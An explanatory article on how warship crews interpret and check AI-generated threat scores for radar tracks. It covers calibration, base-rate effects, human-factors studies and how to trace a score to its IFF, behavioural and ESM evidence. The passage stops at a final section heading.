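# Supporting evidence in AI threat classification at sea: how operators check and challenge a score

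## The shipboard threat score and the people who act on it

A warship's combat system is the computer network that connects the ship's sensors, displays and weapons. The system keeps a continuing record, called a track, of the position, course, speed and identity of each object the sensors detect. Some combat systems also attach a threat score to the track, which is a number or level representing how likely the object is to be hostile or how dangerous it is. A crew member then accepts or rejects the score, with between less than a minute and several minutes to decide.

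A bare score is the number or level alone, for example "hostile, 87 per cent". An operator who doubts it has to start again from the sensor data. Other displays also show the grounds for the score: the sensor detections behind it, the pattern of movement that the software recognised, and any match between a measured signal or image and a stored record of a known radar or platform. Observations that raised the score are supporting evidence, and observations that lowered it are counter-evidence. An operator who doubts the score can then check specific claims.

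### From first detection to a decision about weapons

An aircraft leaves a coastal airfield 100 km from a warship and flies towards it. The ship's radar transmits radio pulses and uses their echoes to measure the aircraft's range and bearing. Many naval radars also measure height. One echo could come from a flock of birds or a wave crest, so the combat system opens a track only after several echoes fit a single moving object. It calculates course and speed from the object's successive positions. Radar alone gives only rough hints about the type of aircraft and none about its owner.

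To find out who an aircraft belongs to, the crew first uses identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio interrogation that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. A valid encrypted military reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly. No reply is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, because the transponder may be broken or switched off, or the ship's own interrogator may be faulty. Airliners also carry transponders, which answer in civil modes.

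Electronic support measures (ESM) are receivers that detect another platform's radar emissions and identify the radar by comparing the signal's frequency and pulse pattern with a library of known radars. A match can narrow down the type of aircraft carrying the radar, but several countries may fly that type. A single ESM receiver gives a bearing without a range, so the system has to work out which track on that bearing is transmitting.

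Ships and aircraft exchange tracks over radio networks called tactical data links, and the main one in NATO is Link 16. A crew can use these links to learn of an aircraft that its own radar cannot yet detect. But if one ship enters a wrong identity, the links can also spread it to the others.

The crew, the software or both use these inputs to classify the contact (as a small jet, say), give it an identity, judge how urgent it is and decide what to do. They may keep watching, send a radio warning, manoeuvre or fire. Johnson, Green and colleagues (2023), in *Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain*, divide this process into 28 functions, from initial detection to the assessment of an attack. They list "classify" and "identify" separately, along with "determine urgency", "determine time available" and "verify rules of engagement" (checking the orders that govern when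 a crew may use force). The list also has two validation steps, one for the detection and a later one for the threat, and a display of evidence would help the crew with both.

The functions don't always run in order. Johnson and colleagues stress that they overlap and repeat. A late IFF reply, for example, can change a contact from "probable attacker" to "friend" after the crew has begun to choose a weapon.

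### Type, ownership and danger

A single score can blur three separate questions: what the object is, whose it is, and how dangerous it is at this moment. Classification determines the object's type, such as fighter, airliner, missile or fishing boat. Identification in the narrow sense determines its allegiance, for which NATO forces use standard labels: pending, unknown, assumed friend, friend, neutral, suspect and hostile. Threat evaluation assesses danger from what the object can do, how close it will come and how soon.

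The answers often conflict. A friendly fighter returning fast and low to its carrier flies much the same path as an attacker. A hostile patrol aircraft flying away may pose little immediate danger, though it is still hostile. A wrong answer to one question can also lead to a wrong answer to the next, as when the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an airliner for an attacking fighter in 1988.

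Suppose the screen shows 0.8 beside an inbound jet. The score might be the probability that the jet is a fighter, the probability that it belongs to the enemy, or a rating of urgency rather than a probability. An operator who has just received a friendly IFF reply needs to know which, because the reply is strong evidence about whose jet it is but is little help in telling whether it is a fighter.

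### Who decides in the combat information center

The crew does this work in the combat information center (CIC), which the Royal Navy calls the operations room. It houses the consoles for sensors, communications and weapons. The commanding officer holds final authority over the ship's weapons and answers for their use. After the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet in December 2024, investigators blamed the cruiser's commanding officer most, Breaking Defense (2025) reported.

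No captain can stay at a console all day, so a US warship has a tactical action officer on watch. This officer directs the ship's sensors and weapons on the captain's behalf and may release weapons within the authority the captain has delegated. British ships divide this work between a principal warfare officer and an air-warfare officer.

The identification watchstander sits below them and is called the identification supervisor on US cruisers and destroyers with the Aegis combat system. This sailor interrogates contacts by IFF, compares the replies with other information and enters or recommends an identity. The identification watchstander is the crew member most likely to notice that a score doesn't match its evidence, and is also among the more junior people in the chain.

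Who can change an identity depends on the change. The watchstander can normally enter a routine one, such as "neutral" for an airliner that matches a civil flight, under written criteria that the commander has approved. The tactical action officer, the commanding officer, or the commander who runs air defence for the whole group of ships usually makes a declaration of "hostile". That label does not by itself give permission to fire, because the rules of engagement set further conditions. The software can also assign identities if the crew has switched on rules that allow it. Navies classify the detailed criteria and alter them between operations, so who can make each change varies by ship and mission.

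### How much time the crew has

Time depends first on when the radar can detect the object at all. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines while the Earth's surface curves away beneath them, so a missile close to the sea stays hidden until it comes over the horizon. In normal air the waves bend slightly downwards. Engineers allow for this by treating the Earth's radius as four-thirds of its real value, which gives the usual formula:

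distance in km = 4.12 × (√radar height in metres + √target height in metres)

With a radar 16 m above the sea and a missile at 4 m, the radar horizon is 4.12 × (√16 + √4), or about 25 km. A missile flying at 290 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in about 85 seconds. The Royal Navy's *Navy tests artificial intelligence against supersonic missiles* (2021) describes an exercise against sea-skimming threats at twice the speed of sound, which would cover the same distance in about 36 seconds.

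The table compares these missiles with slower contacts for the same radar. The aircraft is the one from the coastal airfield. It clears the radar horizon when it climbs above roughly 410 m.

| Contact | Distance at first detection | Speed | Time to reach the ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supersonic missile at 4 m | 25 km | 680 m/s | 36 seconds |
| Subsonic missile at 4 m | 25 km | 290 m/s | 85 seconds |
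| Jet aircraft from the airfield | 100 km | 220 m/s | 7.5 minutes |
| Fast boat, 4 m high, at 40 knots | 25 km | 21 m/s | 20 minutes |

These are upper limits on the time the crew has to think. Suppose the radar needs 10 seconds to form a firm track, and the crew wants to destroy the subsonic missile at least 5 km away with an interceptor that averages 700 m/s. The missile reaches the 5 km mark 68 seconds after it crosses the horizon. Subtracting 10 seconds for the radar and 7 for the interceptor's flight leaves about 50 seconds for the crew to read a score, judge it and give an order. The same calculation for the supersonic missile leaves about 12 seconds.

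Aircraft and boats can also attack from a distance. If the jet carries a weapon with a range of 40 km, the crew has about four and a half minutes before the jet can launch it. That is enough time for a second IFF interrogation, a radio call and a question to another ship. With 12 seconds, the crew can do hardly any of this, and a display that suits the jet may be useless against the missile. An airborne radar can give the crew more time by detecting a low missile beyond the ship's horizon, if the aircraft is in the right place and its data link works.

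### The software that produces the score

Johnson and colleagues divide the history of AI into "waves", following John Launchbury of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The first wave was rule-based expert systems, and the second was statistical learning, including deep neural networks. Data fusion, which combines reports from different sensors, is a separate field that can use either approach. For threat scoring, these give three kinds of classifier, and how easily a system can show its evidence depends on which kind it uses.

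A rule-based classifier applies conditions written by people. One rule might flag any track that flies below a set height, above a set speed, towards the ship and without an IFF reply. The display can simply list the conditions the track met. But a rule doesn't account for anything its writers left out, and a track just inside a threshold gets a different result from one just outside it.

Probabilistic fusion starts with an estimate of how likely a track is to be hostile and adjusts it with each observation. A friendly IFF reply lowers the estimate, and an ESM match with an enemy radar raises it. Since each observation adjusts the estimate separately, the software can report how much each one contributed. The accuracy of the result depends on the probabilities the designers supplied and their assumptions about which observations are independent.

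A learned model, such as a neural network, learns patterns from examples. It can pick up combinations of speed, height and course that nobody thought to write down, but its internal calculations do not form a list of reasons. A second method has to produce the explanation afterwards, and that explanation may be inaccurate. Johnson and colleagues include explainable AI, the research field that tries to show users how such systems reach their outputs, among the topics on which use in combat would depend. They did not test any such system, but scored AI methods against the 28 functions using their own subjective judgement.

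One product may combine all three kinds, with a neural network to recognise a ship in an image, a fusion process to join the image to a radar track, and a rule to raise the alarm.

### What navies have bought, tried and used by late 2026

Navies have used rule-based automation in operations for decades. Aegis crews can activate "doctrine statements", which set the conditions under which the system assigns an identity, recommends an engagement or begins one. Most public information about learned models concerns contracts and trials.

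The firmest recent commitment is a production contract to put the Intelligent Perception System, made by the California company Applied Intuition, on five Arleigh Burke-class destroyers. The company announced the contract on 22 October 2026. According to Naval Today's *Five Arleigh Burke-class destroyers to get AI vessel detection tech* (2026), the system uses cameras and infrared sensors to detect, track and classify vessels. It gives the bridge overlays and alerts about vessels on potentially dangerous trajectories, and it gives the CIC their classifications and predicted movements. The Vanguard USA's *Navy fields Applied Intuition AI on 5 Burke destroyers* cites Breaking Defense for the contract's value of $25 million and adds that the Navy has not named the ships.

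This system covers a contact's type and one kind of danger, collision. Neither report mentions a score for hostility, and a merchant ship on a collision course would trigger an alert even if it wasn't hostile. An earlier prototype collected thousands of hours of data for training the models. In March 2026 Applied Intuition said that prototype also detected and classified objects in real time, but The Vanguard USA, citing the company, writes that it ran no production AI on the ships. The new contract provides for software updates at sea, so the model could change during a deployment while the crew's screen looks the same.

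Other American work is at an earlier stage. Eckstein (2023), in *How the US Navy is creating the ‘nirvana of one combat system’*, reported that the Navy was developing decision aids for its future Integrated Combat System. FedTech's *WEST 2026* (2026) reported that by February 2026 the Navy was piloting AI tools for decision support and maritime awareness, and that its most senior officer, Admiral Daryl Caudle, was "not satisfied" with progress. In August, the Navy tested AI-powered sonar against submarines during a multinational exercise (Peck, 2026, *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter*).

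Britain has tried software much closer to a threat score. In May 2021 the destroyer HMS Dragon and the frigate HMS Lancaster tested two applications against live supersonic missiles, according to the UK government's announcement, *Artificial Intelligence used at sea for first time*. Startle gave the operations room alerts and recommendations about the air picture, and SYCOIEA evaluated threats and advised on weapons. A sailor on HMS Lancaster told the Royal Navy that he had identified missiles "more quickly than usual". The two announcements give no timings or count of wrong assessments, and both describe an experiment, not equipment in service.

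SYCOIEA later became part of the Intelligent Ship project, in which the government's defence laboratory, Dstl, connected a range of AI tools in a simulated operations room. Cooke and Tate (2023), in *Intelligent Ship Phase 2*, describe SYCOIEA as a research demonstrator that assesses whether tracks are threats and recommends actions, which the operator can accept or veto depending on the automation mode. The final evaluation had five runs and a handful of experienced officers with little training on the tools. Connecting the tools seemed to make the work feel less hurried. In the planning and transit phases, it also seemed to lower the officers' situational awareness and their inclination to trust the tools. Cooke and Tate rightly treat these results as only indicative, because the officers ran the connected version first, so practice may explain part of the difference, and the data were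 simulated and clean. The measurements also cover the whole set of tools, so SYCOIEA's effect cannot be separated from that of the others.

In the early trials, operators kept asking each other aloud whether the system was carrying out its tasks, because automated processes ran in the background with little confirmation on screen. The contractor built a monitoring dashboard in response, but the servers lacked the capacity to run it alongside the other tools in the final evaluation. The dashboard covered messages and tasks, and Cooke and Tate do not describe a screen showing why SYCOIEA assessed a track as a threat.

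The clearest public demand for such information comes from the United States and concerns space and missile threats in general, not ships. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for software to fuse radar, video, satellite imagery and intelligence reports. DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* requires outputs with "transparent reasoning, confidence scoring, and data provenance" (a record of where each piece of data came from). New data must reach the display within five seconds, and preferably within two. Five seconds is a tenth of the 50 seconds the crew has in the subsonic example above, but more than a third of the 12 seconds it has in the supersonic one.

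DIU's request does not define transparent reasoning or specify what an operator should see. It also asks for alerts that can feed automated workflows. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) highlights that feature but does not mention the transparency requirement. Classified programmes may have settled these matters, but the public accounts of the destroyer contract, the British trials and the Pentagon request do not show how an operator would see the evidence for and against a threat score.

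## What a confidence score tells an operator and what it leaves out

When a display shows "0.89 hostile" beside an aircraft, the number may be the probability that the aircraft is an enemy, a raw model output that nobody has compared with real outcomes, or an index of danger that isn't a probability. All three look like a probability on the screen, but an operator should treat them differently.

If a score of 0.89 is a calibrated probability, about 89 of every 100 tracks with that score are hostile, and a commander can weigh the risk of attacking one of the other 11 against the risk of waiting.

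A model's raw score is not guaranteed to match how often the model is right. The last step in many neural networks converts internal scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. These numbers resemble probabilities, but the conversion does not check them against what the tracks turned out to be. A network that has fitted its training examples too closely tends to be overconfident about new ones, so perhaps only 60 of every 100 tracks it scores as hostile at 0.89 are hostile.

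A danger index combines measurements using weights the designers chose. Suppose an aircraft rates 0.95 for how close it will pass, 0.8 for speed and 0.9 for how soon it will arrive, and the weights are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The index is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.89. A friendly jet returning to its carrier could easily get the same figure.

### How testers measure calibration

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. To measure it, testers group tracks of known identity by score and compare each group's average score with the share of its tracks that were hostile. The table shows an invented test of 1,000 tracks.

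| Score band | Tracks | Average score | Share that was hostile | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 800 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 120 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 80 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.19 |

The expected calibration error, a common summary, averages the gaps, weighting each by the share of tracks in its band. Here it is 0.8 × 0.03 + 0.12 × 0.15 + 0.08 × 0.19, or about 0.06. That looks small because most tracks are in the lowest band. In the highest band, where a crew is most likely to consider firing, scores are too high by 0.19. Anyone approving a threat display should therefore ask for the gap in each band as well as the average.

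A well-calibrated score is not necessarily useful. If one track in 100 is hostile, software that gives every track a score of 0.01 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish hostile tracks from harmless ones. Testers can guard against this with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, counting hostile as 1 and harmless as 0. For a track scored at 0.89, the squared difference is about 0.01 if the track is hostile and 0.79 if it is harmless. A lower Brier score is better, and software can lower it by separating hostile tracks from harmless ones as well as by being well calibrated.

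Both measures need plenty of tracks with known identities, and hostile ones are rare in peacetime. If a band has 20 tracks and 18 are hostile, the true share could plausibly be from 70 to 97 per cent. Exercises and simulations can supply more tracks, but then the result describes the exercise or simulation.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms when hostile tracks are rare. Suppose a classifier flags 95 per cent of hostile tracks and 5 per cent of harmless ones, and one unknown track in 100 is hostile. Among 10,000 unknown tracks, 100 are hostile, and the classifier flags 95 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless tracks. Only 95 of the 590 flagged tracks, about 16 per cent, are hostile.

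This classifier labels 95 per cent of all tracks correctly, but 84 per cent of its alarms are false. An operator who hears that it is "95 per cent reliable" could easily think that 95 per cent of flagged tracks are hostile.

The same result follows from the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is if the track is hostile than if it is not. For a flag from this classifier, the ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19. The calculation multiplies it by the odds before the flag:

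odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

Odds of 1 to 99 become 19 to 99, which is again a probability of 16 per cent. The base rate is the share of tracks that are hostile before any flag, and changing it can greatly change the probability that a flagged track is hostile.

| Hostile share of unknown tracks | Chance that a flagged track is hostile |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 per cent |
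| 1 in 100 | 16 per cent |
| 1 in 10 | 68 per cent |
| 1 in 2 | 95 per cent |

If one track in 100 is hostile and the classifier catches 95 per cent of the hostile ones, it would have to flag only about one in 840 harmless tracks for a flagged track to be 89 per cent likely to be hostile.

Clark and Bustamante (2008), in *Enhancing Decision Making by Implementing Likelihood Alarm Technology in Integrated Displays*, note that designers can change an alarm's accuracy and its threshold but not the base rate. Designers usually set the threshold low because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm, which leaves the crew to deal with the false alarms.

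### When conditions change

Suppose engineers train and test a classifier on exercise data in which half the tracks are hostile, and that a score of 0.89 is well calibrated on that data. Suppose also that at sea, one unknown track in 100 is hostile. A probability of 0.89 at even odds corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 8. Starting from odds of 1 to 99, the same evidence gives a probability of less than 8 per cent. The software would still display 0.89 unless someone corrected it for the new base rate.

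That correction is simple if the engineers know the new base rate and nothing else has changed, but usually something else has. In one theatre, a fast, low aircraft without an IFF reply may nearly always be military, while in another it may be a civilian helicopter flying to an oil platform. The likelihood ratio is then different, and engineers need tracks with known identities from the new area to estimate it. An opponent can also learn which behaviour raises the score and avoid it. The contract for the five American destroyers allows software updates at sea, which create a similar problem because a calibration test of the old model may not hold for the new one.

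Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) argue in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* that people must readjust their reliance on a system when its performance fluctuates or its advice conflicts with other information. A score alone gives them little help with this, because 0.89 looks the same before and after the software's accuracy has fallen.

An operator's own expectations can add to the error. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), a summary of a Canadian defence research project, describes an experiment in which 28 reservists patrolled a simulated village and decided whether to engage the soldiers they met. When the instructions before a set of encounters warned of a general threat, the reservists reported more hostile contacts. However, they were not significantly better at recognising real ones, and they mistook friendly or neutral soldiers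 for enemies slightly more often. On a ship, the software may already have used an intelligence warning to raise its base rate. An operator who leans towards "hostile" because of the same warning then counts it twice.

### High scores for unfamiliar objects

A classifier trained to recognize three types of aircraft has to divide its output among those three, even when the object is something else. Suppose its internal scores are 4 for an attack jet, 1.5 for an airliner and 0.8 for a patrol aircraft. Softmax, the usual method for converting these into confidence scores, raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. The attack jet gets a confidence score of 0.89. Internal scores of −6, −8.5 and −9.2 also give 0.89, because only the differences between them affect the result. A new type of drone could resemble an attack jet slightly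 more than an airliner and receive a high confidence score, although it is neither.

Adding an "unknown" category is of limited help because engineers must train it on examples and cannot collect examples of everything. Another approach is to change how the software represents uncertainty. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (2022), an article from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, lists four difficulties in combining evidence about identity. The evidence may be imprecise, it may belong to a different object, the sources may conflict, and the true identity may not be on the software's list.

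The transferable belief model is a mathematical theory that can represent different kinds of doubt separately. If a sensor establishes only that an object is either a fighter or an airliner, the software assigns belief to the pair and does not divide it between them until more evidence arrives. It can also leave some belief outside the listed classes when the sources conflict or when no listed class fits. An ordinary probability of 0.5, by contrast, could result from strong evidence on both sides or from no evidence at all. The article on the transferable belief model argues that an automated method should convey uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance to the people making the decision. Operators lose that information if the software reduces it to one number before displaying it.

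### The case for a single number

A single number still has advantages, although some naval officers have disliked numerical ratings. An operator can read it at a glance, which matters when the crew has only 12 seconds to deal with a supersonic missile. The operator can also use it to sort the tracks on a crowded screen. Sorting depends only on the order of the scores, so they don't need to be calibrated as long as hostile tracks generally score higher than harmless ones. In the example above, a crew that examined only the 590 flagged tracks would find 95 of the 100 hostile ones after looking at 6 per cent of the total. A false alarm at that stage takes some of the crew's time but doesn't waste a missile.

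People may also use an automated aid better if they know how far to trust it in each case. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) reports an experiment with an aid that advised pilots about ice on the aircraft. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half of them knew only how reliable the aid was overall, and the other half also saw a continually updated display of its confidence. Pilots with the display had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work.

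This is good evidence that confidence for each case is more useful than one overall figure. McGuirl and Sarter explain that overall reliability gives an operator little help in deciding whether to follow a particular piece of advice. But unlike a crew that fires on an airliner, the pilots could see whether their response was working and change it. The experiment also compared one kind of number with another, so it did not test whether the pilots would have done better still with the evidence behind the aid's advice.

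### Reliability information in combat identification

Experiments on combat identification aids for soldiers test a decision closer to the one operators make on a ship. The aid imitated a rifle-mounted device that sends a laser query to a transponder on another soldier's helmet. As with IFF, a valid reply identifies a friend, but a missing reply doesn't prove that the target is an enemy.

Bryant describes work by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, published in 2009, which tested whether people use such an aid better when they know its reliability. The researchers counted how often participants correctly engaged enemies and how often they wrongly engaged friends. From these rates they calculated sensitivity, which is how well a person tells the two apart, and response bias, which is how readily the person shoots. They then compared each participant's bias with the best possible bias for that condition.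 In a simplified form, the best threshold for shooting is:

threshold = (chance of a friend ÷ chance of an enemy) × (cost of shooting a friend ÷ cost of sparing an enemy)

The threshold is the lowest likelihood ratio at which the participant should shoot, based on what he or she can see of the target. Suppose killing a friend and failing to shoot an enemy are treated as equally bad, and 80 per cent of targets that don't reply are enemies. The threshold is then 0.25, so the participant should shoot even if the target's appearance is up to four times as typical of a friend as of an enemy. If only 60 per cent are enemies, the threshold rises to 0.67. A participant who shoots equally readily in both cases is not making proper use of the aid's reliability. Both thresholds would be far higher if killing a friend were given a realistic weight.

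Participants tended to trust an aid they believed was reliable and to rely on an aid they trusted, but they had difficulty estimating its reliability and were often wrong. Bryant reports that telling them the true reliability led to appropriate trust and reliance. He gives the direction of this effect but not its size, so it would be safer to conclude only that the information helped.

How the display presents reliability also matters. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) compared a graphic that faded as reliability fell with one that showed reliability as a proportion. They also compared displays that combined reliability and identity in one element with displays that kept them separate. Bryant reports that participants told friends from enemies better with the fading graphic and relied on the aid more appropriately with the combined format. These findings support putting a warning about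 a doubtful identity in the identity symbol itself. But they concern a single device and a soldier looking at one target, whereas a naval score may combine several sensors that fail in different ways.

### Alarms that show how likely a danger is

A binary alarm gives the same signal whenever a reading crosses its threshold, while a likelihood alarm, much like a threat score with a few levels, gives different signals for probable and merely possible dangers.

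The difference matters because people often respond to alarms at about the rate at which the alarms are genuine, a habit known as probability matching. Clark and Bustamante give the example of an operator who knows that 20 per cent of alarms are genuine and responds to about one in five. In the naval example, an operator who picked 16 per cent of the 590 flagged tracks at random would examine about 15 of the 95 hostile ones and ignore the other 80. If the alarms had different levels, the operator could spend the same effort on the tracks most likely to be hostile.

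Clark and Bustamante tested this idea on 40 students. Each student flew two simulated flights of 20 minutes, keeping the aircraft level and managing its fuel while an alarm system monitored the engines. Students could ignore each alarm or acknowledge it and see more information about the engine. Some students had binary alarms and others had likelihood alarms, and the probability of an engine fault was either 10 or 90 per cent. Likelihood alarms made the students' decisions significantly more accurate, especially when faults were unlikely, the condition that most resembles peacetime surveillance. They did not change response bias, the students' general readiness to acknowledge an alarm. However, the students were not trained operators and could check an alarm easily.

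Colcombe (2006), in *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into Multi-Task Situations*, found a limit to the benefit. In four experiments, participants used a cockpit display that warned of possible collisions while they performed a tracking task or a memory task. They did worse on the other task when the alarm had a low threshold and produced more false alarms. Three-level alerts did not reduce this effect compared with two-level alerts.

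The two studies may be compatible, because Clark and Bustamante measured decisions about the alarms themselves, while Colcombe's null result concerns the other work that the alarms interrupted. An alarm has already interrupted the operator's task by the time the operator sees that it is only "possible". A tactical action officer may therefore make better decisions about each alert and still lose track of a radio call or another contact.

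Colcombe also warns that people who use an alarm that rarely misses anything tend to stop checking the underlying data, so they are likely to overlook its first miss. In the naval example, the classifier fails to flag five hostile tracks, which are mixed in with 9,405 harmless ones that also have low scores. A crew that sorts its screen by score would look at this group last.

### Information that no score contains

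Better calibration would make a score of 0.89 more accurate, but the operator would still not know which evidence produced it. Two tracks can have the same score for different reasons. One track's score might rest mainly on an ESM match with an enemy radar, which the operator could question if two aircraft were flying on the same bearing. The other's might rest on a fast descent, which the operator could check against the radar's height readings.

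The score also doesn't show whether its sources are working. If the ship's interrogator has failed, every aircraft will appear to ignore IFF, and software that counts a missing reply as evidence of hostility will raise the scores of friends and airliners without showing the operator why. A well-designed model can lower its confidence when it detects a fault, but the operator can't tell from the score alone whether a fall from 0.89 to 0.7 reflects a broken sensor or new evidence that the aircraft is friendly, which call for different responses.

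A confidence score also makes missing information hard to see. A score of 0.89 looks the same whether the crew has interrogated the aircraft three times or hasn't tried, and whether the software has checked civil flight plans or has none for the area.

Most importantly for a crew with little time, the score doesn't show which new observation could change the decision. At 0.89, the odds that the aircraft is hostile are about 8 to 1. Suppose a valid friendly IFF reply is 50 times more likely from a friend than from an enemy. One such reply would cut the probability that the aircraft is hostile to about 14 per cent. Another radar measurement of a speed that the software has already counted might hardly change it. If the crew has 50 seconds, the operator should use them for a second IFF interrogation.

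## Tracing a score to sensor detections, behaviour and library matches

To check a threat score, an operator has to check the sensor detections, behaviour and library matches behind it. Each kind of evidence misleads in a different way. The software also has to combine the evidence by a method that shows what each kind contributed.

### Sensor detections

A detection is one report from one sensor, such as a radar echo, an IFF reply or an ESM bearing. If software interrogates an aircraft and receives no answer, it also records "no reply" as an observation.

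Each detection's record should give the source, time and sensor health, meaning whether the source was working and whether the report is still current and belongs to this track.

Sensor reports go out of date at different rates. A jet crossing in front of the ship at 220 m/s, 50 km away, moves about 7.5 degrees in 30 seconds, so a 30-second-old ESM bearing may now point at another aircraft. But a friendly IFF reply from ten minutes ago is still good evidence if the radar has tracked the same aircraft ever since.

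The link between a sensor report and its track is often the weakest part of the record. At 50 km, an ESM bearing accurate to ±2 degrees covers a strip 3.5 km wide, which may contain several aircraft. Bodenmüller's *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification* describes software from Airbus Defence and Space that first links each report to a track. For many sensors it makes a firm yes-or-no decision, in some cases averaging several attempts before deciding. When the link is doubtful, it can use different probabilities so that the report counts for less. But if the screen shows only "ESM match", the operator can't tell a clear link from one that the software nearly rejected.

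A correct link can also become wrong later. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* considers an enemy aircraft and a civilian one whose tracks cross. If the radar data don't show which is which when they separate, the software should attach the uncertain identity to both. A later report that one is civilian implies that the other is the enemy. That deduction holds only if there were just two aircraft and their earlier identities were right.

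The same article describes joining a new track to an older one that the radar had lost. The new track inherits the old one's history, including its point of origin and any judgement about its intent, so a mistaken join gives it another aircraft's history. The crew needs to know when a crossing or gap occurred and which evidence dates from before it.

### Behaviour

Behavioural evidence comes from a track's speed, course and height over time. The software also estimates how close the object will pass. For a stationary ship and an object on a steady course, the formula is:

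closest approach = distance × sin(angle between the object's course and the direction to the ship)

An airliner 40 km away whose course is 5 degrees off the direct line to the ship will pass about 3.5 km from it. A small error in the airliner's measured course could therefore make it appear to be heading straight for the ship.

Height readings need similar care. Suppose one radar height reading is 300 m too high and the next, 10 seconds later, is correct. An aircraft in level flight then appears to descend at 30 m/s, roughly three times an airliner's normal rate. If the readings were a minute apart, the same error would produce an apparent descent of only 5 m/s. The record of a behavioural signature should therefore state the period it covers, the number of radar updates in that period and the source of the height readings.

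*An Evidential Network Approach Applied to Threat Evaluation in Above Water Warfare* (Hammond, 2017) groups the inputs to naval threat evaluation under capability, proximity and intent. Hammond writes that capability and proximity are fairly straightforward to assess from measurements, but that intent is largely subjective and depends on the object's behaviour, its location and the political climate. A label such as "attack profile" mixes a measurement with an interpretation, and the operator should be able to see the measurement by itself.

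Innocent objects often behave like attackers. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB's *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper from a German sensor maker and a research institute, describes a hypothetical case in which a submarine crew watches a nearby vessel heading towards them. The software predicts an attack if the vessel is a warship, but the same range, course and speed mean only a risk of collision if it is a fishing boat.

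The weight of a behavioural signature depends on the other traffic in the area. If 90 per cent of attackers and 30 per cent of other aircraft fly towards the ship, flying towards the ship has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the ship lies under the approach to an airport, 90 per cent of the other aircraft may also fly towards it. The ratio is then 1, so the aircraft's course is no evidence either way.

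### Library matches

The record of an ESM match should list the measured frequency and pulse pattern, the closest library entry, the next-closest entries and the date of the library.

Library entries can be ambiguous because different radars use overlapping frequencies and pulse patterns. A correct match identifies only the radar, so two steps remain, from the radar to the type of aircraft and from the type to its owner. If each of the three steps is right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain is right only about half the time.

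Library entries also go out of date. New software can change a radar's pulses, and a country can sell its aircraft to another. An outdated library may then produce no match, or a close match to the wrong owner.

Bodenmüller's shipping example uses the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a civil radio system through which vessels broadcast their name, type, position and a nine-digit identity number. Three of the digits show the country of registration. Warships usually have no intelligence database on board to compare with these broadcasts, so the Airbus software looks up the country's allegiance in a simple table. A merchant ship's country of registration often differs from its owner's, and anyone can falsify the broadcast. Bodenmüller's team therefore added consistency checks that alert the operator to suspicious broadcasts. The operator can then exclude the data or mark the vessel as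 a spoofing target.

### Adding up the evidence

The likelihood ratio puts all three kinds of evidence on one scale. Let H mean that the track is hostile, and let E be an observation. Bayes' theorem gives:

P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) ÷ P(E)

P(not H given E) = P(not H) × P(E given not H) ÷ P(E)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(E) and gives the rule already used for alarms, in which an observation multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio. A second observation multiplies the odds again if the two are conditionally independent, meaning that one does not change the probability of the other among hostile tracks or among non-hostile tracks.

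Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. With "prior" for the odds before all the observations and "posterior" for the odds after them, the result is:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + sum of log likelihood ratios

In base 2, each unit is one doubling of the odds. Supporting evidence has a positive value, counter-evidence a negative one, and an irrelevant observation a value of zero.

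The table applies this to two invented tracks. Before any observation, each has a 10 per cent chance of being hostile, or odds of 1 to 9.

| | Track A: ratio | Track A: doublings | Track B: ratio | Track B: doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | 1/9 | −3.2 | 1/9 | −3.2 |
| No IFF reply | 10 | +3.3 | | |
| Closing course | 3 | +1.6 | 3 | +1.6 |
| Speed and altitude profile | 4 | +2.0 | | |
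| No data-link report | 3 | +1.6 | | |
| Position in a friendly recovery corridor | 0.2 | −2.3 | | |
| Match with a missile seeker's radar | | | 24 | +4.6 |
| Posterior odds | 8 | +3.0 | 8 | +3.0 |

Odds of 8 to 1 are a probability of 8/9, so both tracks get a score of 0.89.

More than half of Track A's supporting evidence is an absence of signals. The aircraft has not answered IFF, and no friendly unit has reported it over a data link. However, it is in a corridor that friendly aircraft use to return to their carrier, and without that counter-evidence its score would be 0.98. Track B's supporting evidence, by contrast, is mainly a signal that the ship received.

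The most useful checks are therefore of the interrogator and data link for Track A, and of the signal's bearing and the library entry for Track B. Suppose the receiver reports a seeker match for 48 per cent of hostile tracks and 2 per cent of others, which gives the ratio of 24. If a civil radar common in the area produces the same match, the true rate for other tracks might be 12 per cent. The ratio would then fall to 4 and Track B's score to 0.57.

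### What a missing IFF reply is worth

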